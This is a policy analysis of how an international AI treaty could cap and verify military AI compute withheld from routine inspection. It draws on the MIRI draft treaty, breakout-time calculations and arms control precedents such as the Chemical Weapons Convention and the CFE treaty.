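# Options for bounding military AI compute withheld from routine inspection

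## What a military exclusion is and why it would need a limit

An international agreement to limit AI development would cap the size of the AI systems that states and companies may train. Each member would want proof that the others were keeping to the cap. Under most proposals, inspectors would get that proof by locating the computer chips, counting them and checking what they are running. A military exclusion is a treaty provision that exempts named military or intelligence hardware from routine inspection.

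Some states will probably ask for a military exclusion, which would exempt some of their AI hardware from routine inspection. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have classified work to run on this hardware, and a government may decide that the drawbacks of letting foreign inspectors into the building outweigh the benefits of the treaty. But hardware bought to sort satellite images can also train an AI system that the treaty forbids.

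No AI treaty with inspections is in force as of December 2026. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to develop a framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the agreement that a group of top executives signed with President Trump in September as mainly about self-regulation. Evidence on how an exclusion would work therefore has to come from draft treaties, technical studies and the record of older arms control agreements.

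### Why inspectors would start with the chips

Developing an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the processing capacity used to train or run AI, or the amount of processing done. Training sets the model's weights, the often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm onto a drive and carry it across a border. The hardware that provides compute is harder to move unnoticed, because the most advanced models need thousands of accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100.

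The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, sets out the technical case for verifying AI through compute. Frontier training requires compute, and the amount it uses has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The hardware fills data centres that outsiders can detect, suppliers can withhold it, and inspectors can measure it. Very few companies make this hardware, and one manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board judges current methods for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything to another party, so inspectors cannot yet rely on examining the models themselves.

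Spying is not enough either. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, expect satellites and intelligence services to reveal roughly what data centres and power supply a rival has, but not to give reliable, continuing access to every computation inside. The state under inspection therefore has to cooperate in showing that it has no secret training project anywhere on its territory. It cannot show this directly, but, as Harack and colleagues point out, it can account for a finite input, in this case its accelerators. The more of them it can locate and explain, the smaller any hidden project could be, provided the state has no secret chip production.

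Every accelerator under an exclusion adds to the computing power that inspectors cannot account for, so the number of excluded accelerators matters much more than whether a building is labeled military.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. An H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100, so an accelerator twice as fast counts as two. A training threshold is the total FLOP above which an agreement forbids a training run or requires monitoring of it.

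### The MIRI draft

The most detailed example is a draft published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and provides a treaty text with commentary on each article.

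The text sets two main training thresholds:

| Size of training run | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed after approval, with monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free of oversight |

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of existing models. A single H100 would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP at the speed the draft assumes, but 10^24 is low for a large developer. Scher and colleagues say it is slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models as of August 2025 (DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24), and they count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. They describe their numbers as best guesses, open to revision.

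To make the thresholds enforceable, the draft requires each state to move every cluster of AI chips above a small size (16 H100-equivalents) into a declared facility within 120 days. By the same deadline, the state must submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, or mechanisms on the chips themselves would continuously check how the chips are used. If none of these methods gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

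The draft's rules for the middle band would affect a defence ministry most. Before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can start, the state has to submit the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to the training data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the run in writing. An intelligence agency that wanted to train a mid-sized model on intercepted messages would have to show those messages to its main adversary.

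Arms control treaties generally distinguish routine inspections, which are scheduled or randomly timed visits to declared facilities and need no accusation, from challenge inspections, which another state demands because it suspects a violation. The MIRI draft replaces routine inspections with a near-permanent presence. It also lets any party request a challenge inspection on credible information, and the state concerned (the host state) must open the site within 24 hours of approval, up to 20 times a year. But approval requires a consensus of the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so as drafted either could veto a challenge inspection of its own territory. Challenge inspection is therefore a poor backstop for an exclusion claimed by either of the two states that matter most.

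### What a military would want to hide

The locations of the data centres an army depends on are the most obvious thing for it to keep secret, because an enemy could use them to choose targets. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that regard their accelerators as a crucial part of their strength to resist telling inspectors where they all are. They add that a rival could also use the locations to prepare a cyberattack well short of war.

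A rival that knows the military's capacity, meaning the number and speed of its accelerators, can work out how much AI work the military can do at once. The rival also learns what the military cannot do, which may be worse, because states sometimes bluff about their strength and an accurate count would expose the bluff. The UN Scientific Advisory Board identifies location and capacity as the basic facts most likely to accidentally reveal other strategic information. For instance, a rival that saw a sudden expansion at a site known for codebreaking could infer a good deal about the agency's priorities without seeing any of its code.

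Workloads, the programs that the accelerators run, would reveal which problems the military is working on. A rival that learned whose communications an agency was analysing could change its codes or its habits. Model weights are more valuable, because anyone who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it and can search in private for inputs that make it fail. A rival could also learn from the tempo of operations, meaning how use rises and falls over days and weeks, without seeing any content. It could infer from a surge at an intelligence site that an operation was being prepared, or from a quiet month that nobody was watching.

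An inspector checking compliance with the MIRI ban must determine whether any training run exceeded the threshold, and does not need a model's weights or the subject of its work to do so. The inspector does need to know how many accelerators a state is withholding, because otherwise they cannot tell what the state could do with them.

Political scientists call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff. Revealing the information that would prove compliance can also make a state less secure. Harack and colleagues, who draw on a 2020 article by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare, argue that the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant material is revealed along with the relevant fact, and what rivals can already find out for themselves. A check that revealed only compliance, or only what foreign intelligence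 already knew, might involve no tradeoff.

Two cases in their report show what happens when nobody finds such a check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in large part because effective inspection would have exposed the civilian biotechnology industry and its trade secrets. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared that they would expose the security apparatus protecting his regime and that foreign powers would use the information to attack it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a state that obstructs inspectors is hiding a weapon or only the details of its leader's security. An excluded site, meaning a facility or part of one that holds excluded compute, would invite the same suspicion even if its owner were keeping all its commitments.

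Harack and colleagues build their analysis on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions, two of which concern secrecy: that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes, and that future treaties might have to place even very sensitive uses under detailed, verifiable rules rather than exempt them. Verification plans must therefore be compatible with secrecy from the start. These assumptions are a stress test, not a forecast of what states will sign. The test is sensible because a plan that works only on civilian data centres fails as soon as a state has enough military ones.

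They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification for weapons that carry AI on board. The argument over exclusions is therefore much more about military data centres, where large training runs happen, than about the processor inside a drone.

### Three ways to treat military compute

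A treaty could have no military exclusion, as in the MIRI draft. Its listed exceptions to the training rules include safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but not defence. It instead offers militaries less intrusive inspection. Sensitive facilities might get more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and tighter security when inspectors do enter. Scher and colleagues recognise that some agencies will want no monitoring at all, including of large classified computers that exceed the size limit but aren't used for AI. They argue that someone must still check those machines. They also concede that different rules for different sites could hurt the agreement if members see them as unfair.

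This design leaves no accelerators unaccounted for, but states may refuse to join. Scher and colleagues themselves expect major military powers to join only if the agreement fits their security interests. If a state finds the terms intolerable and stays out, the agreement will cover neither its military accelerators nor its civilian ones.

The opposite course is an open-ended exclusion, under which a state decides for itself what counts as military and does not have to report a total. This is the easiest version to sign, but it also lets a state defeat the treaty by reclassifying its data centres. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents, spread over ten declared data centres of equal size, and inspectors have accounted for all of them. The state then notifies the inspectorate that one data centre now serves the ministry of defence. The inspectors leave and the site comes off the register,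 but the accelerators and the cabling that joins them stay in place. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, those 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours.

Outsiders could see only the notice, which would comply with the treaty even though the run would break it. The notice could also be truthful. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring. A single cluster can serve a logistics command and a commercial developer in the same week, so its owner can often honestly call it either military or civilian.

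Rivals would have to plan for the worst, whatever the state did with its excluded compute. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that under schemes that rely on owners volunteering their chips, China and the United States will each assume that the other is hiding some. An open-ended exclusion would give both a legal way to hide chips, and each new notice from one side would give the other a reason to issue its own.

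A bounded exclusion falls between these designs. The state may keep inspectors away from its most sensitive hardware, but only up to a stated quantity, and other members have some means of checking that quantity. In the example, if the limit were below 10,000 H100-equivalents, the notice itself would be a violation, visible before any training began. The state has to disclose something about its capacity, which is a real secret, but it can still conceal its workloads and weights, and perhaps the locations of its hardware.

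Negotiators could combine several measures to set such a bound and check it:

- With a declared ceiling, the state names the maximum compute that it may hold under the exclusion.
- Transfer accounting has inspectors record every accelerator that passes from the declared stock into a military inventory, so that they can compare the running total with the ceiling.
- Monitoring from outside lets other states estimate the size of an excluded site from signs such as its power supply and waste heat.
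- In an escorted inspection, host-state staff accompany the inspectors under managed access, which means that the host may cover, move or switch off sensitive items but must still answer the compliance question.
- An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes-or-no answer.
- Chips that report only totals would use attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its own identity, state or use, to disclose how much they had computed without disclosing what.

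How low the ceiling must be depends on the breakout time: how long the excluded compute would need to complete a forbidden training run.

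## How much excluded compute would be enough to break an agreement

Breakout time is the result of one division:

t = F / (N × r)

F is the training threshold in FLOP, N is the number of excluded H100-equivalents, r is the useful speed of each in FLOP per second, and t is the time in seconds to reach the threshold. Doubling the number of chips halves the time, and raising the threshold tenfold multiplies the time by ten.

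The rate r is an H100 chip's rated speed multiplied by its utilisation, the share of that speed that does useful work. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a coarse but fast format called FP8, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Training runs don't reach that speed because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. MIRI's researchers assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic, making r about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A less skilled developer would need longer, and one that trained in 16-bit numbers would need about twice as long. The optimistic figure is still the sensible one for setting a limit, because the main concern is a state with good engineers.

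### MIRI's 16-chip line

MIRI explains why it exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents in the notes to another version of the treaty, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Sixteen chips at the assumed speed perform 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so an unregistered cluster of that size could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, in 7.3 days. MIRI accepts this because reaching 10^24 FLOP, where the ban starts, would take two years, which it considers "somewhat impractical".

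Cost and detection also influenced the choice. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because small clusters are harder to find. The notes say the limit might have to drop to 8 anyway, and a footnote to the treaty's definitions says 16 is already twice the level the book calls clearly safe. The notes also rely on a separate ban on AI research to stop small runs from becoming more dangerous over time, but inspectors would find that ban hard to enforce inside a building they may not enter.

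A military exclusion would cover far more than 16 chips. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, a state could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit, in about 12 days. With 10,000 running for 90 days, it would reach about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 77 times that limit.

### How many chips each threshold allows

Negotiators can also rearrange the formula to find the largest exclusion they can permit, N = F / (t × r), once they choose a threshold F and the shortest breakout time t they can accept. At the assumed speed, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

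| Training threshold | Chips allowed for a 30-day breakout time | For 90 days | For one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (MIRI's limit for further training of existing models) | 39 | 13 | 3 |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's limit for new models) | 390 | 130 | 32 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,900 | 1,300 | 320 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 39,000 | 13,000 | 3,200 |

Thirty-two H100s fill four ordinary servers and cost about $1 million at the mid-2025 price. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 newer and faster chips, would exceed the limit. An intelligence agency could run a decent model for some of its analysts on 32 chips, but it couldn't process a country's satellite imagery or serve an army. MIRI's threshold therefore leaves almost no room for an exclusion with a one-year breakout time. A ministry might start to take an offer seriously at around 3,200 chips (roughly $100 million of hardware), which would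 require a threshold of 10^26, 100 times MIRI's.

Even these allowances are generous, because breakout time protects other states only if they notice the run and can react before it ends. Nobody outside an excluded site would see a run begin, so if nothing else gave it away, the state could keep training for the whole life of the agreement. For a ten-year agreement, the allowances in the one-year column shrink by a factor of ten, to 3 chips at 10^24 and 320 at 10^26. A ten-year training run would normally make little sense because newer chips and methods would overtake it, but a treaty that froze both would remove that drawback.

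The 30-day column, by contrast, makes sense only if some other check would reveal the run almost at once and the other members would act within weeks. Scher and colleagues discuss a related worry about their own plan, which is that a state that openly abandoned the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories' supply chain might put superintelligence a decade or more away. They keep the chips to preserve the use of existing AI, and rely on strong verification and political will to offset the added risk. Those safeguards are harder to rely on for excluded chips, because inspectors do not monitor them and outsiders cannot switch them off.

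### How this compares with what armed forces hold

Governments rarely publish how many accelerators their armed forces have, and public data is incomplete even for civilian machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* covers more than 500 systems, but only an estimated 10–20% of what exists. Most of the evidence on military compute is about purchases.

The evidence on purchases is best for China. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the People's Liberation Army published over three years. The documents show the army acquiring advanced American chips and AI models trained on American compute or derived from American models. But such documents are a poor guide to the total, since an army is unlikely to advertise its most secret purchases.

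C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, similarly found restricted chips in multimillion-dollar contracts whose buyers mostly had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. It also identified 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. This is a tiny sum for the industry, and there is no evidence that all the chips went to the military. But the same sum would have bought about 430 H100s at the mid-2025 price, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in 27 days.

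Another approach is to start from the national total and consider what share the armed forces might hold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's compute, so the total would be about 2 million. With 1% of that, or 20,000 H100-equivalents, the armed forces could reach 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours and 10^26 in about two months. The uncertainty is itself a problem, because the low and high smuggling estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, hundreds of times the largest one-year allowance in the table.

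Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a US national project pooling present and future American hardware could reach about 27 million H100-equivalents and perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. The formula here gives a similar 2.3 × 10^29. An allowance of 3,200 chips would be 0.012% of that American stock and 0.16% of China's 2 million. Both shares are far below what a major military power would find natural, and the same allowance would constrain the United States much more relative to its stock.

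None of these hypothetical armies would be near the frontier of AI development. The largest systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had more than 100,000 chips by early 2025. At the speed assumed here, 100,000 H100s could perform 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, the figure would be about ten times higher by the end of 2026. This is only an extrapolation, because many developers do not publish how much compute they use. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A state could therefore break a low threshold with a model that would have looked ordinary in 2025. Whether that would defeat the agreement depends on what else the state could do with the excluded chips.

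### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts a FLOP in 2026 the same as a FLOP in 2030, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, negotiators would have to divide both the threshold and the permitted exclusion by three every year to keep preventing the same capability. An allowance of 3,200 chips would shrink to about 1,070 after one year and 120 after three. The allowance of 32 would shrink to one chip after about three years.

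Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate hides. The same paper credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar invention would cut the safe exclusion from 3,200 chips to about 440, perhaps without warning. The MIRI draft addresses this by banning the research that could lead to such inventions. An agreement without that ban would need a ceiling that falls on a schedule, and negotiators would still have to guess how fast it should fall.

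An agreement can permit even less excluded compute if a state can start from an existing model, because the state can then skip most of the work and do only the extra training. MIRI's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to that extra training, but a state with 1,000 chips could cross it in 28 hours. The state wouldn't need to steal a model, because it could download one. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that, if trends held, models with downloadable weights would match Fable and Mythos, two powerful Anthropic models, within 6 to 12 months. The owner of an excluded site could copy such a model onto its chips and train it further.

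Distillation also reduces the number of chips needed to break an agreement. A developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which provides some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without repeating it. The formula counts only the new model's FLOP. The Chinese army's purchases of distilled models suggest that this is already a normal way to obtain military AI. The compute saved depends on the task and the developer's access to the stronger model, so no single multiplier is worth putting into a treaty.

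In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, and chips that generate text usually run well below 50% utilisation. If utilisation fell to 20%, a run on 1,000 chips would take 29 days instead of 12 to reach 10^24 FLOP, which would permit a somewhat larger exclusion. But a modest amount of reinforcement learning can add a lot to an existing model, and the relevant limit in that case is 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues worry that innovations that make much better use of this kind of computation could undermine thresholds designed for an older style of training. On balance, reinforcement learning is probably a reason for a smaller exclusion.

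A state might also spread its excluded chips over several sites. So far this has made large training runs harder, because the chips in a run must exchange results constantly and long distances slow the exchange. Alexander writes in the same Astral Codex Ten essay that the largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. The formula therefore overstates what scattered chips could do in a very large run.

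The difficulty of splitting a training run across sites is much less reassuring when the compute threshold is low, because it may rule out a frontier model while leaving a banned one within reach. A thousandth of the 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP that a leading system of early 2025 could perform in 90 days is 7.7 × 10^23, just short of the threshold for MIRI's ban. The treaty's definitions partly address splitting by treating chips as one cluster if their owner networks them to work together, wherever they are. Likewise, a limit on excluded compute at each site would be worth little without a limit on the national total.

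The most serious omission is that a state might not train anything, and might instead run existing models as AI researchers to look for better algorithms. As a rough example, a model that uses 100 billion weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word) needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If an H100 managed 5% of its rated speed, it could produce about 500 tokens per second, so 1,000 H100s could run 10,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens per second each. The true number could be several times higher or lower, but an excluded site of modest size could clearly run a large number of AI researchers.

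Running a model does not change its weights, so none of this counts towards a training threshold, however low. Scher and colleagues argue that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how it runs as well as how developers train it. Their draft concentrates on training, and they say that controls on use would be more invasive. A military that objects to inspectors asking whether it is training a model would object more to them asking what its models are working on. The alternative is to set the size of the exclusion by what the chips could do in research, but nobody has a formula for that as simple as t = F / (N × r).

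### Why Plan A tolerates far more

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in July 2026, deals with far more unmonitored compute than MIRI would allow. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, open AI research to everyone, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The two countries register nearly all their chips and put them in data centres that both can audit. Because they cannot find every chip, *Plan A* examines how much compute a determined cheat could hide and what it could achieve with it.

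Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The remaining 1.5% in Alexander's summary is therefore close to the top of the plan's range.

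Alexander also describes the 98.5% as a share of China's chips, which is a very different claim. If China owned a tenth of the world's compute, hiding 1.4% of the world total would mean hiding 14% of its own. An inspector who expected to find 98.5% of China's chips would greatly underestimate how much might be missing.

The branch of the scenario where China attempts a covert project assumes that it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. By the formula, these chips would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 34 minutes and one of 10^26 in a little over two days. There are more than 15,000 times as many of them as the 32 chips that MIRI's threshold would allow for a one-year breakout time. Yet Alexander reports that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster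 and faster.

The two plans differ so much because they aim to prevent different things. MIRI wants to prevent any training run above a fixed size, whoever does it. *Plan A* would let legal AI development keep advancing, and aims to prevent a secret project from overtaking everybody else. About half of the 200 million chips would be used openly for AI research and development, so the covert project would have roughly a two-hundredth of its legal competitors' compute. *Plan A* treats compute as a main driver of progress and expects such a project to fall behind. It also prefers legal progress to come from additional compute, because a covert project could copy published algorithms but not data centres.

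This reasoning depends heavily on compute remaining the bottleneck. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant asks what would happen if a covert project developed a brain-like design that needed far less compute. The reply is that such sudden improvements have been rare at much less than frontier scale, and that nothing in the plan makes them more likely. This is a fair argument from base rates, but it is weaker for a project that can run thousands of AI researchers. Since the plan makes all research public, a covert project would also have access to any breakthrough made elsewhere.

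In the scenario, a covert project has less than a 10% chance of success, because it would have to progress fast enough while staying hidden. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that a state might cheat even at those odds, since the deal would slow its rival whether or not the secret project succeeded. This is a good objection, because even a failed project could be worthwhile unless discovery brought a heavy penalty.

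*Plan A*'s tolerance for hidden compute doesn't apply to a military exclusion, however. *Plan A* gives a secret project low odds of success partly because it might be detected, but the owner of an excluded site can openly buy power and recruit staff, and has the right to keep inspectors out. The excluded compute would also add to any the state had hidden. If a state could already hide 500,000 H100-equivalents, a legal exclusion of the same size would double the compute available for a secret project.

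## Declared ceilings on what is withheld

The best-developed ceiling in arms control is on nerve agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets each member keep small amounts of the real chemicals, up to a fixed limit, to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes.

### The chemical weapons allowance

The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents and has the tightest controls because these chemicals have very few peaceful uses. Part VI of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules for handling them.

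Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may make, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. "Protective" covers only work directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, according to the treaty text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention.

Within those purposes, the state may keep only the types and quantities that it can justify. It may never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year, whether by making the chemicals, taking them from old weapons stocks or receiving them from another member. The yearly limit stops a state from using up its tonne and replacing it several times in a year.

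Most production must take place at a single small-scale facility, and Part VI limits both the equipment and the output there. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. Because of these limits, a state that decided to cheat would have to produce slowly or build another plant.

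The state may have one other facility that makes up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes. Further facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for those civilian purposes don't have to declare anything or admit inspectors. This is the only real exemption from inspection in Part VI, and it does not cover protective work, which is the kind armies do.

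The state must give notice of all other facilities. At least 180 days before a new facility starts work, it must provide the location and a detailed technical description, and it must give the same notice of any planned changes. It must declare planned production at least 90 days before each year begins, and what it actually made, used and stored within 90 days after the year ends. It may transfer the chemicals only to another member. Both sides normally have to announce the transfer 30 days ahead, and the recipient may not pass the chemicals on.

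Inspectors check all this in person and with instruments they leave on site. At the single small-scale facility, they verify that the state has declared its production correctly and stayed within the one-tonne limit. At the 10 kg facilities, they also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted any material.

By March 2026, 24 states, including the United States, China, India, Pakistan and Iran, had declared that year's plans for Schedule 1 facilities, so there must be at least 24 such facilities. The count comes from *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), a note from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) shows that 21 of the 24 met the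 October deadline.

In 2024, 11 of 200 industrial inspections were at Schedule 1 facilities, according to the annual report from OPCW (2025). These visits took 229 inspector days, or about 21 each, compared with about 8 each at ordinary chemical plants. So the permitted military allowance gets closer attention than most of the civilian industry. A government could cite the Convention as a precedent for setting a ceiling on military compute, but not for exempting the data centres under that ceiling from inspection.

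The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne allowance is a model from an easier field. The eight states that admitted to having chemical weapons declared 70,494 tonnes of the most dangerous category, about 8,800 tonnes each on average, so one tonne is 0.011% of the average stockpile. By coincidence, 3,200 H100-equivalents would be almost the same share of the compute available to an American national project. But these states accepted the allowance after agreeing to destroy their chemical weapons, and they need only a little nerve agent to test gas masks. No major power has offered to give up military AI, and an intelligence agency can always use more chips.

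A ceiling depends on honest declarations, even with inspectors. In 2024, OPCW staff were still trying to resolve gaps in Syria's original declaration, made more than ten years earlier.

### Limits on closed areas and on police vehicles

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, limits how much of the search area a host state could close to inspectors if a suspicious explosion led to an inspection. The treaty's Protocol allows each closed site to cover at most 4 square kilometres, and all of them together at most 50. The sites must be at least 20 metres apart and have clear boundaries that inspectors can reach. An analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website gives the largest possible search area as 1,000 square kilometres, so a state could close at most 5% of an area that size.

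Inspectors could still put equipment right up to the boundary of these sites and look at any open ground inside. If they showed that they needed to go in, the host would have to admit some of them for specific tasks, under managed access. No real inspection has used these rules, because the treaty is not in force. China and the United States have not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to the CTBTO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

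Area would be a poor unit for limiting compute. At 72 chips to a rack, 3,200 chips would fit into 45 racks, or one large room, and a building covering a small part of 4 square kilometres could hold far more chips than could safely be exempt from inspection. Negotiators could borrow the idea of limiting both each site and the total, and the rule that inspectors may work right up to a site's edge. They would also have to replace the 20-metre gap between sites with a rule about networks, since a fast cable across that gap would let two data centres work as one.

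The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, dealt with a problem closer to military reclassification. It limited armies' armoured vehicles, but many states also had internal security forces with their own vehicles. A state could have met its limit by transferring some of the army's vehicles to the interior ministry.

Article XII, in the treaty text on the FAS website, allowed each state to assign 1,000 armoured infantry fighting vehicles to internal security forces without counting them towards its ordinary limits. Any above 1,000 did count, so each extra vehicle left room for one fewer in the army. A state could keep no more than 600 of its internal security vehicles in one sensitive zone on the treaty's flanks. The article also required states to prevent these forces from acquiring more combat capability than they needed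 for internal security.

For compute, this would mean treating chips above the allowance like any others. Suppose an agreement limited a state to 100,000 H100-equivalents and let its military hold another 3,200 outside that limit. If the military wanted 5,000, the extra 1,800 would count against the 100,000, giving civilian ministries and companies a reason to object. If the agreement instead limited training runs and set no national total, the extra 1,800 would have to go into inspected data centres.

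This arrangement is closer to a true exclusion than Schedule 1 is. The treaty's inspections were meant to verify the ordinary limits, which did not cover the first 1,000 vehicles. Its drafters evidently worried about a build-up outside the limits, because Article XIX let members withdraw if another state's holdings there grew enough to pose an obvious threat to the balance of forces. An AI agreement could include the same right for excluded compute, but a state could use that right only if it could see the growth, which is much harder with chips than with armoured vehicles.

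### What to count, and in what unit

Governments have discussed limits on military AI mostly in terms of what weapons may do. The main 2026 proposal to track each state's military AI compute is *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, want participating countries to build a tamper-resistant system, modelled on nuclear monitoring, to monitor the compute used to develop military AI. They argue that monitoring only the military would avoid the damage that general controls might do to innovation and privacy.

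This is almost the reverse of a military exclusion, since it would monitor only the military's chips. It would not enforce a training threshold, because a state could do the forbidden run in a civilian data centre. The paper does not propose a ceiling or a unit. It hypothesizes that compute is more closely related to risk in military uses than in AI generally, and recommends research to test this.

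Some evidence already counts against the hypothesis. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of weapons controls based on compute, points out that Ukraine's military uses very small models on Nvidia Jetson Orins, which are roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200. These processors can make a weapon much more dangerous while staying far below a training threshold. The hypothesis may hold up better for planning systems and intelligence analysis, which can use large models.

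The Ukrainian example also shows why a ceiling must carefully define which chips it covers. The MIRI draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, including the small processors known as NPUs, and Scher and colleagues note that an annex would have to make this definition more precise. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so 45,000 drones with a Jetson Orin each would use up an allowance of 3,200 H100-equivalents, although nobody could train a large model on processors scattered along a front line. A sensible ceiling would exclude chips installed in weapons and vehicles, but count them if their owner removed and networked them.

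For the chips that remain, negotiators have four plausible units:

| Unit | What a checker needs | Effect of better technology |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | A count | Each faster replacement adds compute |
| H100-equivalents | A count and an agreed speed for every model of chip | The unit adjusts for faster chips, but not for better algorithms |
| Megawatts of power | A reading of the site's supply | More efficient chips do more work with the same power |
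| FLOP per year | A trusted record of what the chips did | The unit adjusts for faster chips, but not for better algorithms |

A limit on the number of chips is the easiest ceiling to check but also the easiest to get around. If a state replaces 3,200 old chips with 3,200 that are twice as fast, its count stays the same but its breakout time halves.

A ceiling could be set on power use, which outsiders can estimate without entering the site. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 3,200 of them need about 2.2 megawatts before cooling. But a military base may use that much power for other things, and a limit in megawatts would favor the state with the most efficient chips. Power is probably better as a cross-check than as the ceiling itself.

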